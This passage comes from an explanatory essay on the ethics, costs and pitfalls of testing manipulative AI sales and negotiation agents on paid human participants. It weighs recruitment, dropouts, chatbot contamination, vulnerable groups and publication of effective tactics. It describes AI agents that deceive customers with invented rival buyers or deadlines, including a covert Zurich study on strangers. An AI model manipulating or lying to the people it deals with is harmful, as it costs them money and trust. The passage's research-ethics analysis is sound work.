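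High stakes are expensive as well as ethically difficult, and bonuses can take up most of the budget. Godazgar and colleagues paid around £6 per hour plus an average bonus of about 80p. At those rates, a 20-minute negotiation would cost about £2.80 per person, or £16,800 for the 6,000 people needed in the earlier invented example, before platform fees. With an average bonus of £50, the total would be £312,000.

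High-stakes tests would be cheaper to run in poorer countries, where the same sum is worth more. But the Belmont Report warns against choosing people because they are easily available, in a compromised position or easy to manipulate. It also treats an excessive reward as undue influence, because it may persuade people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

Many participants do not finish. Of the 3,249 people who joined a group in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment, 2,234 remained in the final sample. At that rate, a study that needs 6,000 people would have to recruit about 8,700. Dropouts can also distort a comparison if more people quit when the agent is unpleasant. Researchers should report the dropouts for each version of the agent and let participants leave the negotiation without leaving the study, so that they can reject a bad deal and still receive their basic pay. This also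 gives researchers a more realistic measure of walking away.

Paid online participants may also differ from ordinary customers. Some take part in many studies and have learned to expect tricks. People who dislike being manipulated may refuse to join a study that mentions it. Participants may also be in a hurry to finish, and so could accept poor terms they would reject in a shop.

Participants who use chatbots to write their answers are a particular problem for a transfer test, because the "person" in the negotiation is then partly a model. In the earlier invented example, training gained 12 points against held-out models and 3 against people. If one participant in five let a chatbot do the bargaining, the measured gain against "people" would be 4.8 points:

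(0.8 × 3) + (0.2 × 12) = 4.8

Even if the agent gained nothing from real people, the same mixture would produce an apparent gain of 2.4 points. Researchers can disable pasting and check for implausibly fast typing, but people can still retype a reply from their phone. Researchers could test whether the online results are reliable by having a smaller group negotiate in person under supervision. Some real customers will use chatbots too, but they belong in a separate comparison.

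The people whom manipulation could hurt most are also the hardest to study. The US exemption excludes children and adults who cannot decide for themselves whether to take part. Researchers may also choose to exclude people in financial difficulty or distress, and an ethics committee may require it. These exclusions protect vulnerable people, but they also mean that a reassuring result applies to healthy adults with little at stake, not to a confused pensioner or someone about to lose their home. Under the Belmont Report, researchers may study vulnerable groups, but they must justify involving them and should turn to less burdened groups first. Researchers could sensibly start with people at low risk and involve others only if the first results suggest a serious danger that milder methods cannot measure.

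Researchers also have to decide what to publish about tactics that work. Invented deadlines are already well known, so reporting their average effect gives little help to a dishonest seller. Releasing the trained agent, or a list of its most effective messages for each kind of customer, would help much more. But other researchers cannot check whether a message was manipulative if they never see it. One compromise is to publish the methods, the average effects and a few harmless examples, and let other researchers inspect the rest under supervision. *Engineered Persuasion* kept participants' identifying details and workplace information out of its public data, which protects privacy but does not resolve whether to publish effective wording.

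### Should these tests happen at all?

One argument for testing manipulative agents on people is that customers may meet them anyway. A company can give different versions of a sales agent to different customers and keep whichever earns more, without checking whether it does so by lying. An ethics committee would at least require researchers to limit the harm and explain the study to participants afterwards. Without human evidence, regulators would have to rely on tests with simulated partners, which can miss dangerous tactics and flag harmless ones. A study in which a few thousand consenting adults risk a small bonus could prevent losses for many more people who never agreed to be manipulated.

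There are also good arguments against it. Someone has to build a manipulative agent to test it, and businesses can learn from the results which lies are worth telling. Debriefing may not undo everything that participants came to believe. A company could also use a reassuring result from a cheap, low-stakes study to defend an agent that it then uses on desperate tenants. Better consent forms would not protect those tenants, because they were not in the study.

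These objections matter much less when researchers test a single known tactic than when they test a trained manipulator. Having a seller invent a rival buyer does little harm if the participants are adults who know that the seller may bluff, only a small bonus is at stake, and they are repaid afterwards. Such a test also teaches dishonest sellers almost nothing new. Testing a fully trained agent needs more justification: evidence that its tactics work on people, a limit on what anyone can lose, and someone who can stop a conversation that turns cruel. Using it secretly on strangers, as in Zurich, would require a benefit that no consensual test could provide, and the Zurich team did not show such a benefit.
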